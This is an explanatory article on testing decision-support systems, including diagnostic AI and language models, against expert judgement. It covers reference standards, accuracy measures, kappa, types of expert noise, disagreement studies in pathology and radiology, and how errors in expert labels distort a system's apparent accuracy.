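# Evaluating decision-support systems against human expert judgement: expert calibration and expert inconsistency

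## How experts are used to test decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, a classification or a probability to use in a decision. Hospitals use many of them. *What does it mean to provide decision support*, a paper on medical tools, describes alerts that warn staff of an emergency or a mistaken drug dose, reminders that guard against forgotten steps, and diagnostic aids. Courts use similar software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and moderators at online platforms use it to find posts that may break the rules.

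In principle, the person stays in charge. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 makes this a condition for exempting certain medical decision-support functions from US regulation as medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which functions qualify. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, one criterion is that the software must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

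One way to test a decision-support system is to run it on cases with known answers and count how often it is right. Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002), in *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, explained that this is often impossible in medicine, because sometimes nobody knows the appropriate response and sometimes there is no single simple one, as when several treatments are defensible. Even a trustworthy score can be hard to interpret, because 80% correct may be excellent on one task and dangerous on another. Developers often design these systems to perform as well as human experts, so testers rely on experts both for the answers and for a sense of what counts as good enough.

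### Three roles for experts

Hripcsak and Wilcox distinguished three roles that experts can play in testing a decision-support system. To supply the reference standard, which is the set of answers counted as correct, experts work through the same cases as the system, and the tester combines their answers. As judges, experts rate the system's answers directly. As comparison subjects, they do the same task as the system and are scored in the same way. Each role needs a different study design and can go wrong in different ways.

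In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, for example, three experts supplied the reference standard by independently rating exam questions, and the researchers scored three language models against the majority rating. When all three experts disagreed, the researchers used the lowest of the experts' ratings. The analysis therefore gave equal weight to questions on which the experts agreed completely and questions on which they split three ways.

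A single study can also use experts in every role. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) took 76 cases from a Boston emergency department and asked two senior physicians and two OpenAI models to list up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. These physicians served as the comparison, and two other senior physicians scored every list without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. According to an earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a list gets five if it contains the exact diagnosis and zero if nothing on it comes close. For the lists made when patients arrived, the stronger model, o1, earned a four or a five in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. Those figures depend on which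 physicians the researchers chose to make the diagnoses and which they chose to score them.

In another part of the same study, the reference standard came from experts. Brodeur and colleagues drew on earlier work in which 553 clinicians estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The clinicians' estimates were judged against reference probabilities that a much smaller panel of experts had set using published estimates.

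Comparing a system with the same experts who set the reference standard creates a problem. In *A Validation of an Intelligent Decision-Making Support System for the Nutrition Diagnosis*, four experts on patients recovering from weight-loss surgery wrote diagnosis reports for fifteen case studies and settled their disagreements by consensus, which became the reference standard. The researchers then compared the success rates of the same four experts with the system's performance. This favours the experts, because each of them helped set the standard and the system did not.

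### When to use experts at all

Hripcsak and Wilcox had asked how to use experts when a test needs them. Replying in the same issue of the journal, Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, took up the prior question of when a test needs them. He argued that an evaluator should first try to design the test around a reliable external standard, and should fall back on expert opinion only if none can be found.

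Miller thought that such standards were available more often than evaluators assumed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases in which a biopsy, an autopsy or a laboratory test has settled the diagnosis. Evaluators can also enrol patients whose diagnosis is still unknown and follow them under a fixed protocol until they meet diagnostic criteria chosen in advance. Miller would drop any patient whose diagnosis never became clear.

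Both proposals have drawbacks. Miller conceded that old published cases cannot show how a system performs in current care, where no definitive answer exists yet. Dropping the unresolved patients probably removes some of the cases in which a clinician would most have wanted help. Treatment is even harder to evaluate, because nobody sees what a different drug would have done for the same patient. Randomised trials can get round this, but they need many clinicians and patients and take a long time. Miller allowed that expert opinion may have a place where a trial isn't possible.

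Experts tend to be involved even when an external standard establishes what the patient had, because someone must still judge whether the system's answers match it. Brodeur and colleagues tested a model on 143 of the journal's published cases, the kind of material Miller recommended. Two physicians had to decide whether each list of suggestions contained the right diagnosis, or something close enough to it, and they gave the same score in 120 of the 143 cases.

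Miller was more worried that experts tend to give an answer when asked for one, even if the evidence does not support it. He imagined a computer-generated patient with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. The program has produced these findings from its template for lupus, an autoimmune disease, but a panel of experts decides that Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, is the best diagnosis. Miller thought neither answer was correct, because a true expert would say that the findings are too vague to support any specific diagnosis. He added that experts rarely say so when someone is consulting them as experts.

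He also objected to testing the system alone. Users solve clinical problems, with or without software, so what matters is whether a user does better with the system than without it. Testing users with the system can lead to a very different conclusion from testing the system alone. Brodeur and colleagues reported earlier results on six diagnostic cases in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median score of 92% alone. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians with only conventional resources scored 74%. Anyone who had tested only the model would have expected a much larger benefit than the two percentage points the physicians seem to have gained.

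The two positions are complementary, as Miller said. His rule narrows the range of tests that need expert answers, but many still do, especially those where the task is to choose a treatment or interpret an ambiguous image.

### Two meanings of a correct answer

This exchange reflects an ambiguity in the word "correct" that the developers of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics, had already met. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on their experience, distinguishes two meanings, the answer that eventually turns out to be true and the answer that a human expert gives when presented with the same information as the program.

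A recommendation can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out to be wrong. Suppose that a program recommends drugs to cover the four most plausible bacteria, and the laboratory later grows a rare fifth that no expert had expected. The program was wrong according to the laboratory result, but right by the standard of what anyone could reasonably have concluded at the time. Whether the patient recovers is not a reliable test either, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others improve on the wrong drug. MYCIN's developers therefore counted the program as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be mistaken.

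Treating the experts' answer as correct by definition was reasonable for a program meant to match specialists, but it means that a system can at best equal them in the test. If the system finds something the experts missed, the test counts it as an error. Testing against later findings can show that a system is better than the experts, but it also penalises the system for failing to predict what nobody could have known.

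*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) proposes using the terms accuracy, sensitivity and specificity only when a system is tested against a reference standard, defined as the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. This may be a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a substitute that closely tracks the clinical outcome. Under this proposal, researchers who have neither can still compare their system with expert opinion, but they should report the result as agreement.

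According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth, five of the main guidelines for reporting such studies say that researchers should describe the reference method, why they chose it, and the number, qualifications and variability of the people who labelled the cases. None of the guidelines includes reporting whether those people reached their answers independently of the test. A paper can therefore meet every requirement even if its reference answer is only an expert's reading of the same image that the software received.

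### The basic measures

The arithmetic is the same wherever the answers come from. In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients have a disease, and a system gives each patient one of four probabilities of having it.

| Probability given by the system | Patients | With the disease | Without the disease | Sensitivity if "yes" starts at this row | Specificity if "yes" starts at this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
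| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 45% | 97% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 75% | 83% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | | |

Turning these probabilities into a yes or a no requires a decision threshold, the probability above which the answer counts as yes. Suppose a hospital sets the threshold so that 60% and 90% count as yes. Of the 40 patients with the disease, 18 + 12 = 30 get a yes. Sensitivity is the share of actual positive cases that get a yes, so here it is 30/40, or 75%. Of the 60 healthy patients, 14 + 36 = 50 get a no. Specificity is the share of actual negative cases that get a no, so here it is 50/60, or 83%. The other 17% of healthy patients get a false alarm, and that share is the false positive rate.

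Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a threshold of 30%, the system catches 36 of the 40 patients with the disease, but the number of healthy patients who get a false alarm rises from 10 to 24. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss the disease than to raise a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between sensitivity and the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point. In this example, the 60% threshold gives a false positive rate of 17% and a sensitivity of 75%. The area under the curve is the chance that the system gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.85, while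 random guessing would give 0.5. An expert who answers only yes or no has a single operating point and no curve.

Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Here they match exactly. Of the 20 patients given a 90% probability, 18 have the disease, and of the 40 given 10%, 4 have it. If the system had instead given the same four groups probabilities of 99%, 90%, 70% and 50%, it would have ranked the patients in the same order, so the ROC curve and its area would not change. But only a tenth of the patients given 50% would have the disease, and a doctor who trusted that figure would treat far too many people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends separately assessing discrimination (how well the system ranks cases), calibration, and the usefulness of the resulting decisions. Researchers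 report discrimination more often than calibration.

The last measure compares raters with one another and needs no reference standard. Let two experts give a yes or a no to the same 100 patients. Each says yes to 40 of them; they agree on yes for 30 patients and on no for 50. Their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that would happen by luck, however. Two people who said yes to 40% of patients at random would agree 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the room above chance the raters have filled:

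κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance can lower kappa sharply when nearly every case falls into one category, because chance agreement is then high. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians rating a model's choice of diagnostic tests agreed on 113 of 130 cases (87%), yet kappa was only 0.26 because most of the choices earned the top mark. Raters can also have a high kappa and still be wrong. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses’ thresholds*, a paper on nurses who assign priority codes to callers by telephone, points out that the system would fail if the nurses agreed with one another on the wrong codes.

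All of these measures use the experts' answers without adjustment, but those answers have three faults. First, experts are inconsistent, so two experts, or the same expert on two occasions, may answer the same case differently. Second, experts usually do not state their uncertainty, and when they do give a probability, it may be badly calibrated. Third, a yes-or-no answer does not show the expert's decision threshold, and two experts who judge a patient's risk to be the same can give opposite answers if their thresholds differ.

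## How much experts disagree with one another and with themselves

Two experts can answer the same case differently because one is stricter on every case, because they react differently to particular cases despite being equally strict overall, or because one gave an answer that he or she would not repeat a week later. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separated these causes in *Noise* (2021). The division is also useful for testing AI systems, as Borgohain and Mariathas showed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), because each kind of inconsistency must be measured with a different study.

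### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Level noise is a stable difference in leniency between experts. Pattern noise is a difference between experts that depends on the case, and occasion noise is variation in one expert's judgements of the same case from one time to another. In an invented example, two physicians each estimate many times how likely each of two patients is to have a disease, without remembering their earlier answers. Their average estimates are as follows.

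| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Physician B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 45% |

Physician A averages 40% and physician B 50%, so each is 5 points from the overall average. This is level noise. If nothing else separated the two, A would have given 35% and 45%, and B would have given 45% and 55%. Each of the actual figures differs from these by another 5 points, perhaps because A finds something reassuring in patient 1 that B doesn't. This is pattern noise. Suppose also that on any given day each physician's answer is 4 points above or below his or her own average for that patient, which is occasion noise. The squares of the three add up:

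total noise² = level² + pattern² + occasion² = 5² + 5² + 4² = 66

A single answer therefore typically differs from the average for that patient by about 8 points (the square root of 66). A study in which every expert sees each case once can measure level noise, but it can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise unless some experts answer the same case twice.

### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

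The physicians who rated a model's choice of diagnostic tests had high raw agreement but a low kappa. The reason is easier to see with the formula for kappa written as one minus a ratio:

κ = 1 − (actual disagreements / disagreements expected by chance)

In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), a study of a microscope technique for checking breast tissue during surgery, two pathologists each made the same 146 evaluations. Readers can use the published agreement and kappa figures to calculate how many disagreements chance would have produced.

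| What the pathologists rated | Agreement | Actual disagreements | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tumour was present | 97.3% | 4 | 69 | 0.942 |
| Whether the specimen was suitable | 98.6% | 2 | 5.7 | 0.651 |
| Whether the image had artefacts | 84.2% | 23 | 36 | 0.355 |

The pathologists agreed more often about suitability than about tumours, yet kappa was much lower for suitability. They must have rated nearly every specimen suitable, so chance would have produced only about six disagreements. They disagreed on two, a third as many, so kappa is about two thirds. With so few unsuitable specimens, one more disagreement would have reduced kappa to roughly a half.

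Kappas from different studies are hard to compare because kappa depends on how common the disease is among the patients. *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists* (Al-Khawari, Athyal and colleagues, 2010) gives this warning about readings of lung scans. To compare kappas, a reader also needs each study's raw agreement and mix of cases.

### Disagreement between experts

The mix of cases affects raw agreement too. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 115 practising pathologists from eight US states. Each pathologist read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per case. They sorted the slides into four categories: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells that have not spread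 beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three experienced breast pathologists set the reference standard by reading every slide separately and then meeting to settle their differences.

Overall, the 115 pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, but the rate varied greatly between categories.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who matched it | Chose something less serious | Chose something more serious | Panel members' own first readings that matched |
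|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

On one slide that the reference panel called atypia, 13 of 27 pathologists agreed, 9 said benign and 5 said DCIS. The panel members also had trouble with atypia. Before they met, all three had agreed on only 75% of the slides.

The overall figure of 75.3% probably exaggerates disagreement in ordinary practice. Elmore's team deliberately included many difficult cases, so atypia made up 30% of the test, compared with 4% to 10% of real biopsies. *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, an article in the cancer newspaper *The ASCO Post*, reports an estimate that a consensus panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses in practice, where easy cases are far more common than hard ones. When the diagnosis is atypia,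 however, the panel would confirm only about 38% and would consider 54% too serious.

*Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a 2024 review of biopsies from the lining of the womb, found that agreement was worst for atypical hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that falls between the benign categories and cancer. Agreement on that diagnosis ranged from 7.1% to 98.1% across six studies. An evaluator can therefore make experts look reliable or unreliable by choosing how many borderline cases to include.

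### One expert on two occasions

*COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* (van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues, 2022) reports how often one radiologist gave the same chest X-ray the same grade twice. The radiologist graded 1,208 images of COVID-19 patients as normal, mild, moderate or severe, then graded them all again four months later. The two grades matched for 833 images (69%), differed by one class for 367, and differed by more than one class for 8.

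In all, six radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, graded the images, and they were unanimous on only 18%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 69% for the radiologist who graded twice, because six people have many more chances to disagree than one person reading twice. Comparing pairs is fairer, and two trainees chose the same class for 62% of the images. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of grades rank the images, and is 1 when the order is identical. Pairs of experienced radiologists scored between 0.67 and 0.78, and the radiologist who graded twice scored 0.77. This radiologist was about as consistent over four months as the most similar pair of colleagues were with each other.

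The radiologists again disagreed most about cases in the middle of the scale. All six agreed on 31% of the images with a median grade of normal and 26% of those with a median grade of severe, but on only 4% of the moderate ones. The single radiologist who regraded the images was also less consistent on those that had divided the group, repeating the original grade for 65% of them, compared with 89% of the unanimous images. Some of this gap would arise anyway, because a mistake in that radiologist's first reading would also have prevented a unanimous grade, but it fits the idea that much of the disagreement between experts comes from cases on which each of them is unsure.

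One radiologist is a small sample, but pathologists are also inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own earlier reading on only 53% of atypia cases, slightly higher than the 48% agreement with the panel that Elmore and colleagues found.

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software professionals to estimate how many hours they would need for sixty programming tasks. The professionals made their estimates in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, which gave 42 pairs of estimates by the same person for the same task. The larger estimate exceeded the smaller by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%. One person estimated 80 hours for a task in one session and 30 in another.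 Every participant had at least one task for which their two estimates differed by a factor of two or more.

The tasks were small, and errors partly cancel when people add estimates. Summing each person's estimates for the six tasks reduced the inconsistency from 50% to 36%. But the specifications were clearer than usual and the participants had enough time, so Grimstad and Jørgensen suspect that estimates in ordinary work are at least as inconsistent.

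### Physicians grading AI answers

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, has the largest set of expert judgements in this section. It scores language models' responses to health questions against criteria that a good response should meet. Physicians judged whether particular responses met particular criteria, partly so that researchers could check automated graders against physicians' judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response judged against one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they judged the criterion met about 77% of the time, chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 65% of cases, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

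Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the yes-or-no judgements by source. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of it. This is level noise, and it corresponds to a physician's approval rate typically differing from the average by about 7 percentage points. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case.

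They interpret this remainder as a combination of pattern noise and occasion noise. The share of each is unknown because no physician judged the same case twice.

Even the combined figure of 81.8% seems too high, because the statistical model had terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If two physicians agreed that one response met a criterion and that another failed it, the difference between the responses still went into the 81.8%. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, two judgements that differ have a variance of 0.5, and two that match have a variance of 0. Pairs of physicians differed about 22% of the time, so the average variance within a case was about 0.11, compared with 0.18 for all the judgements together. By this rough estimate, disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation. Very little of that is level noise, so the finding that a few harsh or lenient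 graders are not the main problem still holds.

It was also hard to predict which cases would divide the physicians. The criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 medical specialties in pairs and found no significant difference in any of the 300 comparisons. A model using simple features such as response length had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.58, and models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

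Whether the user's question involved uncertainty, and of what kind, did make a clear difference. A separate group of physicians had already recorded this for 8,526 of the cases.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This is probably because the physicians were judging responses, not treating patients. When the evidence is unsettled, they can agree that a good response should express uncertainty. When a question leaves out the patient's age or other symptoms, each physician has to imagine the missing facts, and they may also differ over whether the model should have asked for them. Consistent with this,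 disagreement was highest (30.0%) for criteria about seeking context and lowest (19.2%) for criteria about hedging, which concern how a response expresses uncertainty. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians would agree on a diagnosis or treatment when the medicine is ambiguous.

Missing context also has a small effect by one measure. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, because they still agreed on 72% of the cases with missing context and disagreed on 13% of those with no uncertainty. Missing context matters more to the total number of disagreements. If supplying the missing information lowered the disagreement rate in those cases from 28.0% to 13.2%, the rate for cases with no uncertainty, nearly a third of the disagreements in the whole group of cases would disappear. This estimate is optimistic, since cases with missing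 context may differ from the others in additional ways.

### Mistakes and reasonable differences

A disagreement rate doesn't show whether anyone made a mistake. If one pathologist sees invasive cancer on a slide and another sees benign tissue, at least one of them is wrong. But if two doctors recommend different treatments because one gives more weight to survival and the other to side effects, they may both have understood the case correctly. The specialists who assessed MYCIN's choice of antibiotics often disagreed with one another, and some of their disagreements may have come from similar differences in priorities. HealthBench's developers, quoted by Borgohain and Mariathas, mention unclear criteria and differences in risk tolerance and communication style as causes of disagreement.

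Repeat readings help to separate error from reasonable differences of opinion. A radiologist's values and training are unlikely to change much in four months, so it is hard to attribute the new grades given to 31% of COVID-19 images to such differences. Stable differences between radiologists are harder to interpret. In the same study, van Assen and colleagues found that two of the six radiologists tended to give higher grades than the rest and two lower. They may have seen different things in the images, or they may have drawn the line between moderate and severe in different places.

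Atypia raises the same difficulty. Elmore and colleagues point out that breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant and that pathologists impose the boundaries. They also acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than those of the 115 pathologists. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about where the boundary should be. The disagreement still matters to patients, because a more serious diagnosis can lead to surgery or drugs that a woman doesn't need.

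How much disagreement is acceptable also depends on what the decision is for. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) observe in *(De)Noise* that variation between people can contain valuable information about their knowledge, moral views and experience. Insurers and credit-rating agencies, however, expect identical cases to get the same treatment whichever employee handles them. An insurer therefore has good reason to treat a difference between two employees' figures as a fault, even if each employee could defend their own. But if experts reasonably differ and the tester of a decision-support system keeps only one answer, the system loses marks for agreeing with the other experts.

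### Whether expertise requires agreement

In *Expert judgment: Some necessary conditions and an example* (1974), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement between experts is a necessary condition of expertise. On this view, if people who claim the same skill give different answers to the same case, their claim is in doubt.

Where each case has one correct answer, disagreement among experts limits how accurate they can be on average. The two trainees in the COVID-19 study chose different classes for 38% of the images, and at most one of them can have been right about each of those. Even if both were right every time they agreed, their average accuracy could not have been higher than 81%, which is the 62% of images they agreed on plus half of the remaining 38%.

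Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence about any one of them. One trainee could have been right about every image and the other about only 62%, and the agreement rate would be the same. An expert who is better than the rest of the field will often disagree with it. The argument from disagreement is also weaker where several answers are defensible. Shanteau, another psychologist, noted that researchers often seem perplexed when experts disagree, and collected quotations going back to 1764 to show that people have long thought disagreement necessary.

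Einhorn's condition is more useful for ruling experts out than for confirming that they are right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently, but whose reasoning has no link to performance. Two astrologers trained on the same handbook would presumably also agree. Experts with the same training can make the same mistake, and no measure of agreement would reveal it.

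The most consistent of the seven software professionals gave paired estimates that differed by a median of 11%, but that person's estimates in an earlier experiment had missed the actual effort by a median of 81%. Grimstad and Jørgensen found no clear relationship between consistency and accuracy across the group, although seven people are too few to rule one out.

Other evidence fits Einhorn's expectation that experience brings agreement. In the breast biopsy study, pathologists who read at least twenty breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. But pathologists with a primary academic post also matched the panel more often than those with no academic affiliation, and the panel members were known for research and teaching. The higher agreement could reflect better diagnosis or merely shared conventions.

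Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments whose real prices were known, and then to review their estimates. Some participants reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. Their final estimates were closer to one another and to the real prices than those of participants who reviewed their estimates one at a time. Accuracy presumably rose with agreement because the majority had usually ranked the apartments correctly. The same method can increase agreement on questions without a known answer, but then nobody could tell whether accuracy had also improved.

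## What errors in the expert answers do to a system's measured accuracy

When expert answers are the reference standard, a system is marked wrong if it correctly answers a case the expert got wrong, and marked right if it repeats the expert's mistake. The size of the distortion depends mostly on whether the system tends to be wrong about the same cases as the expert, but also on how often the expert is wrong and how common the condition is.

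### When the mistakes are unrelated

Suppose first that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, which statisticians call conditional independence. The system is then just as likely to detect the disease in patients the expert missed as in those the expert caught, and just as likely to raise a false alarm about a healthy patient whether or not the expert did. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* describes conditional independence as a reasonable assumption when two tests work by different mechanisms.

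If an expert with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the expert says yes to 90 of the sick patients and, wrongly, to 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A perfect system says yes to only the 90 sick patients in this group of 180, so its sensitivity measured against the expert's answers is 90/180, or 50%. The expert says no to the other 820 patients, 10 of whom are sick. The system says yes to those 10, so its measured specificity is 810/820, or about 99%.

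Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, uses the term "apparent" for figures like these, which describe performance against the reference and not against the truth. With p for the share of patients who have the disease, Se and Sp for the system's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se′ and Sp′ for the expert's, the formulas are:

apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] / [p·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′)]

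apparent specificity = [(1 − p)·Sp·Sp′ + p(1 − Se)(1 − Se′)] / [(1 − p)·Sp′ + p(1 − Se′)]

The denominator of the first formula is the share of patients for whom the expert says yes. The numerator has two terms, the share for whom the expert and the system both correctly say yes and the share for whom both wrongly say yes. The second formula has the same structure for answers of no.

A worse system can have the same apparent sensitivity as a perfect one. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, worked through the same case for a system whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Its apparent sensitivity is also 50%, because half of the expert's "yes" group is sick and half is healthy, and the system flags 80% of the sick half and 20% of the healthy half. A coin toss would also score 50%. The three differ only in apparent specificity,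 which is 99% for the perfect system, 79% for Foody's and 50% for the coin toss.

The distortion also changes with the mix of patients, even if the system and the expert stay the same.

| Patients with the disease | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect system | Apparent specificity of a perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

Researchers often prefer sensitivity and specificity to other measures because neither depends on how common the disease is when the reference is perfect. Foody points out that this advantage disappears when the reference has errors. The same system could look poor at finding disease in a screening programme and good at it in a specialist hospital only because the expert's false alarms outnumber the real cases in the screening programme but not in the hospital.

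### When the system and the expert make the same mistakes

If the expert's and the system's mistakes are unrelated, and both are better than guessing, the system's measured accuracy is lower than its true accuracy, or at best equal to it. Shared errors raise measured accuracy. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half of the items are truly positive, and the expert labels are right for 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. A system agrees with 90% of the labels. It could be perfect and disagree only with the labels that are wrong. But it could also be right just 80% of the time if, in a test of 100 items, it repeated all ten of the experts' mistakes and made ten more on items they had labelled correctly. It would then agree with the labels on the 80 items that both got right and the ten that both got wrong.

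When a question has only two possible answers, two people who are both wrong must have given the same answer. This leads to a simple rule:

true accuracy = agreement with the expert + expert's error rate − 2 × share of cases both get wrong

In the example, the system's true accuracy is the 90% agreement rate plus the expert's 10% error rate, minus twice the rate of shared errors. Shared errors can make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of cases, so true accuracy can be anywhere from 100% down to 80%. The tester can count the agreements and may have some idea of the expert's error rate, but can't tell from the labels how many errors are shared. Rechecking the cases on which the system and the expert disagree would show how many mistakes the expert made alone. If the tester knows the expert's total error rate, subtracting those mistakes gives the number of shared errors. Otherwise, the tester would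 also have to recheck cases on which they agree, because all the shared errors are in that group.

Foody's figures show how much difference this can make. The table again assumes 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, and an expert with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| True sensitivity and specificity of the system | The system's mistakes | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement with the expert |
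|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 80% | Unrelated to the expert's | 50% | 79% | 74% |
| 80% | Include all of the expert's | 94% | 89% | 90% |

A hospital that saw only the apparent figures would probably prefer the system in the last row to the perfect one. By the rule above, if an expert is right 70% of the time, a system that repeats all of the expert's mistakes would agree with the expert in 80% of cases, even if the system were right only half the time.

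Even a partial overlap between a system's errors and the experts' can inflate its measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example of a test that catches 80% of cases, compared with a reference that catches only half and never raises a false alarm. If their results are unrelated among patients with the disease, the test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If the results have a correlation of 0.4 among those patients, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

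Obradović's method calculates the range of true values that fit the data when the overlap is unknown. For figures like those of Resnick and colleagues, the range for both sensitivity and specificity is 80% to 100%. The range is narrower if we assume what Obradović calls a tendency to wrongly agree, meaning that when the reference is wrong, the system is more likely than not to make the same mistake. The system then shares at least half of the reference's errors, and the range shrinks to between 80% and 90%, so neither true value can be higher than the apparent 90%.

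Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid test for COVID-19. In the study behind its emergency authorisation in the United States, the test missed 15.4% of the infections detected by PCR, a laboratory test. Both tests rely on a swab, so both will probably miss an infection if there is no virus where the swab was taken. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false alarms, Obradović estimated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

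### Why shared errors are likely

Systems that learn from expert labels are especially likely to share the experts' errors. Training adjusts a system to match the labels, so if radiologists regularly mistake a harmless shadow for pneumonia, the system will learn to call it pneumonia too. It is less likely to learn occasional slips, because nothing in the image predicts them. When the tester then takes the reference standard from the same radiologists, or from others with the same training, the learned mistake counts as correct.

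A system can also make the same errors as experts without having learned them from experts, because some cases are hard for anyone who has only the image to go on. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five designs to sort skin lesions into eight diagnoses using dermatoscope images, which are magnified and show structures below the skin's surface. Each network was tested on images left out of its training, and all five designs misclassified 823 of the images. If every image had been equally difficult, the number misclassified by all five would have been about three at most.

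The networks had similar training, so the images they all got wrong were not necessarily hard. Cino and colleagues therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than twenty years' experience, to diagnose 190 of those images and 80 that every network got right.

| Dermatologists' results | Images all networks got wrong | Images all networks got right |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the label | 29.6% | 66.2% |
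| Kappa between dermatologists and labels | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 53% | 90% |

The networks probably hadn't learned these errors from dermatologists. Cino and colleagues traced the labels for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 came from laboratory examination of the tissue. Poor image quality explains some of the errors, but the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise inadequate. A few of the labels may also be wrong, since pathologists disagree about tissue too, and in those cases the networks and the dermatologists could both have been right.

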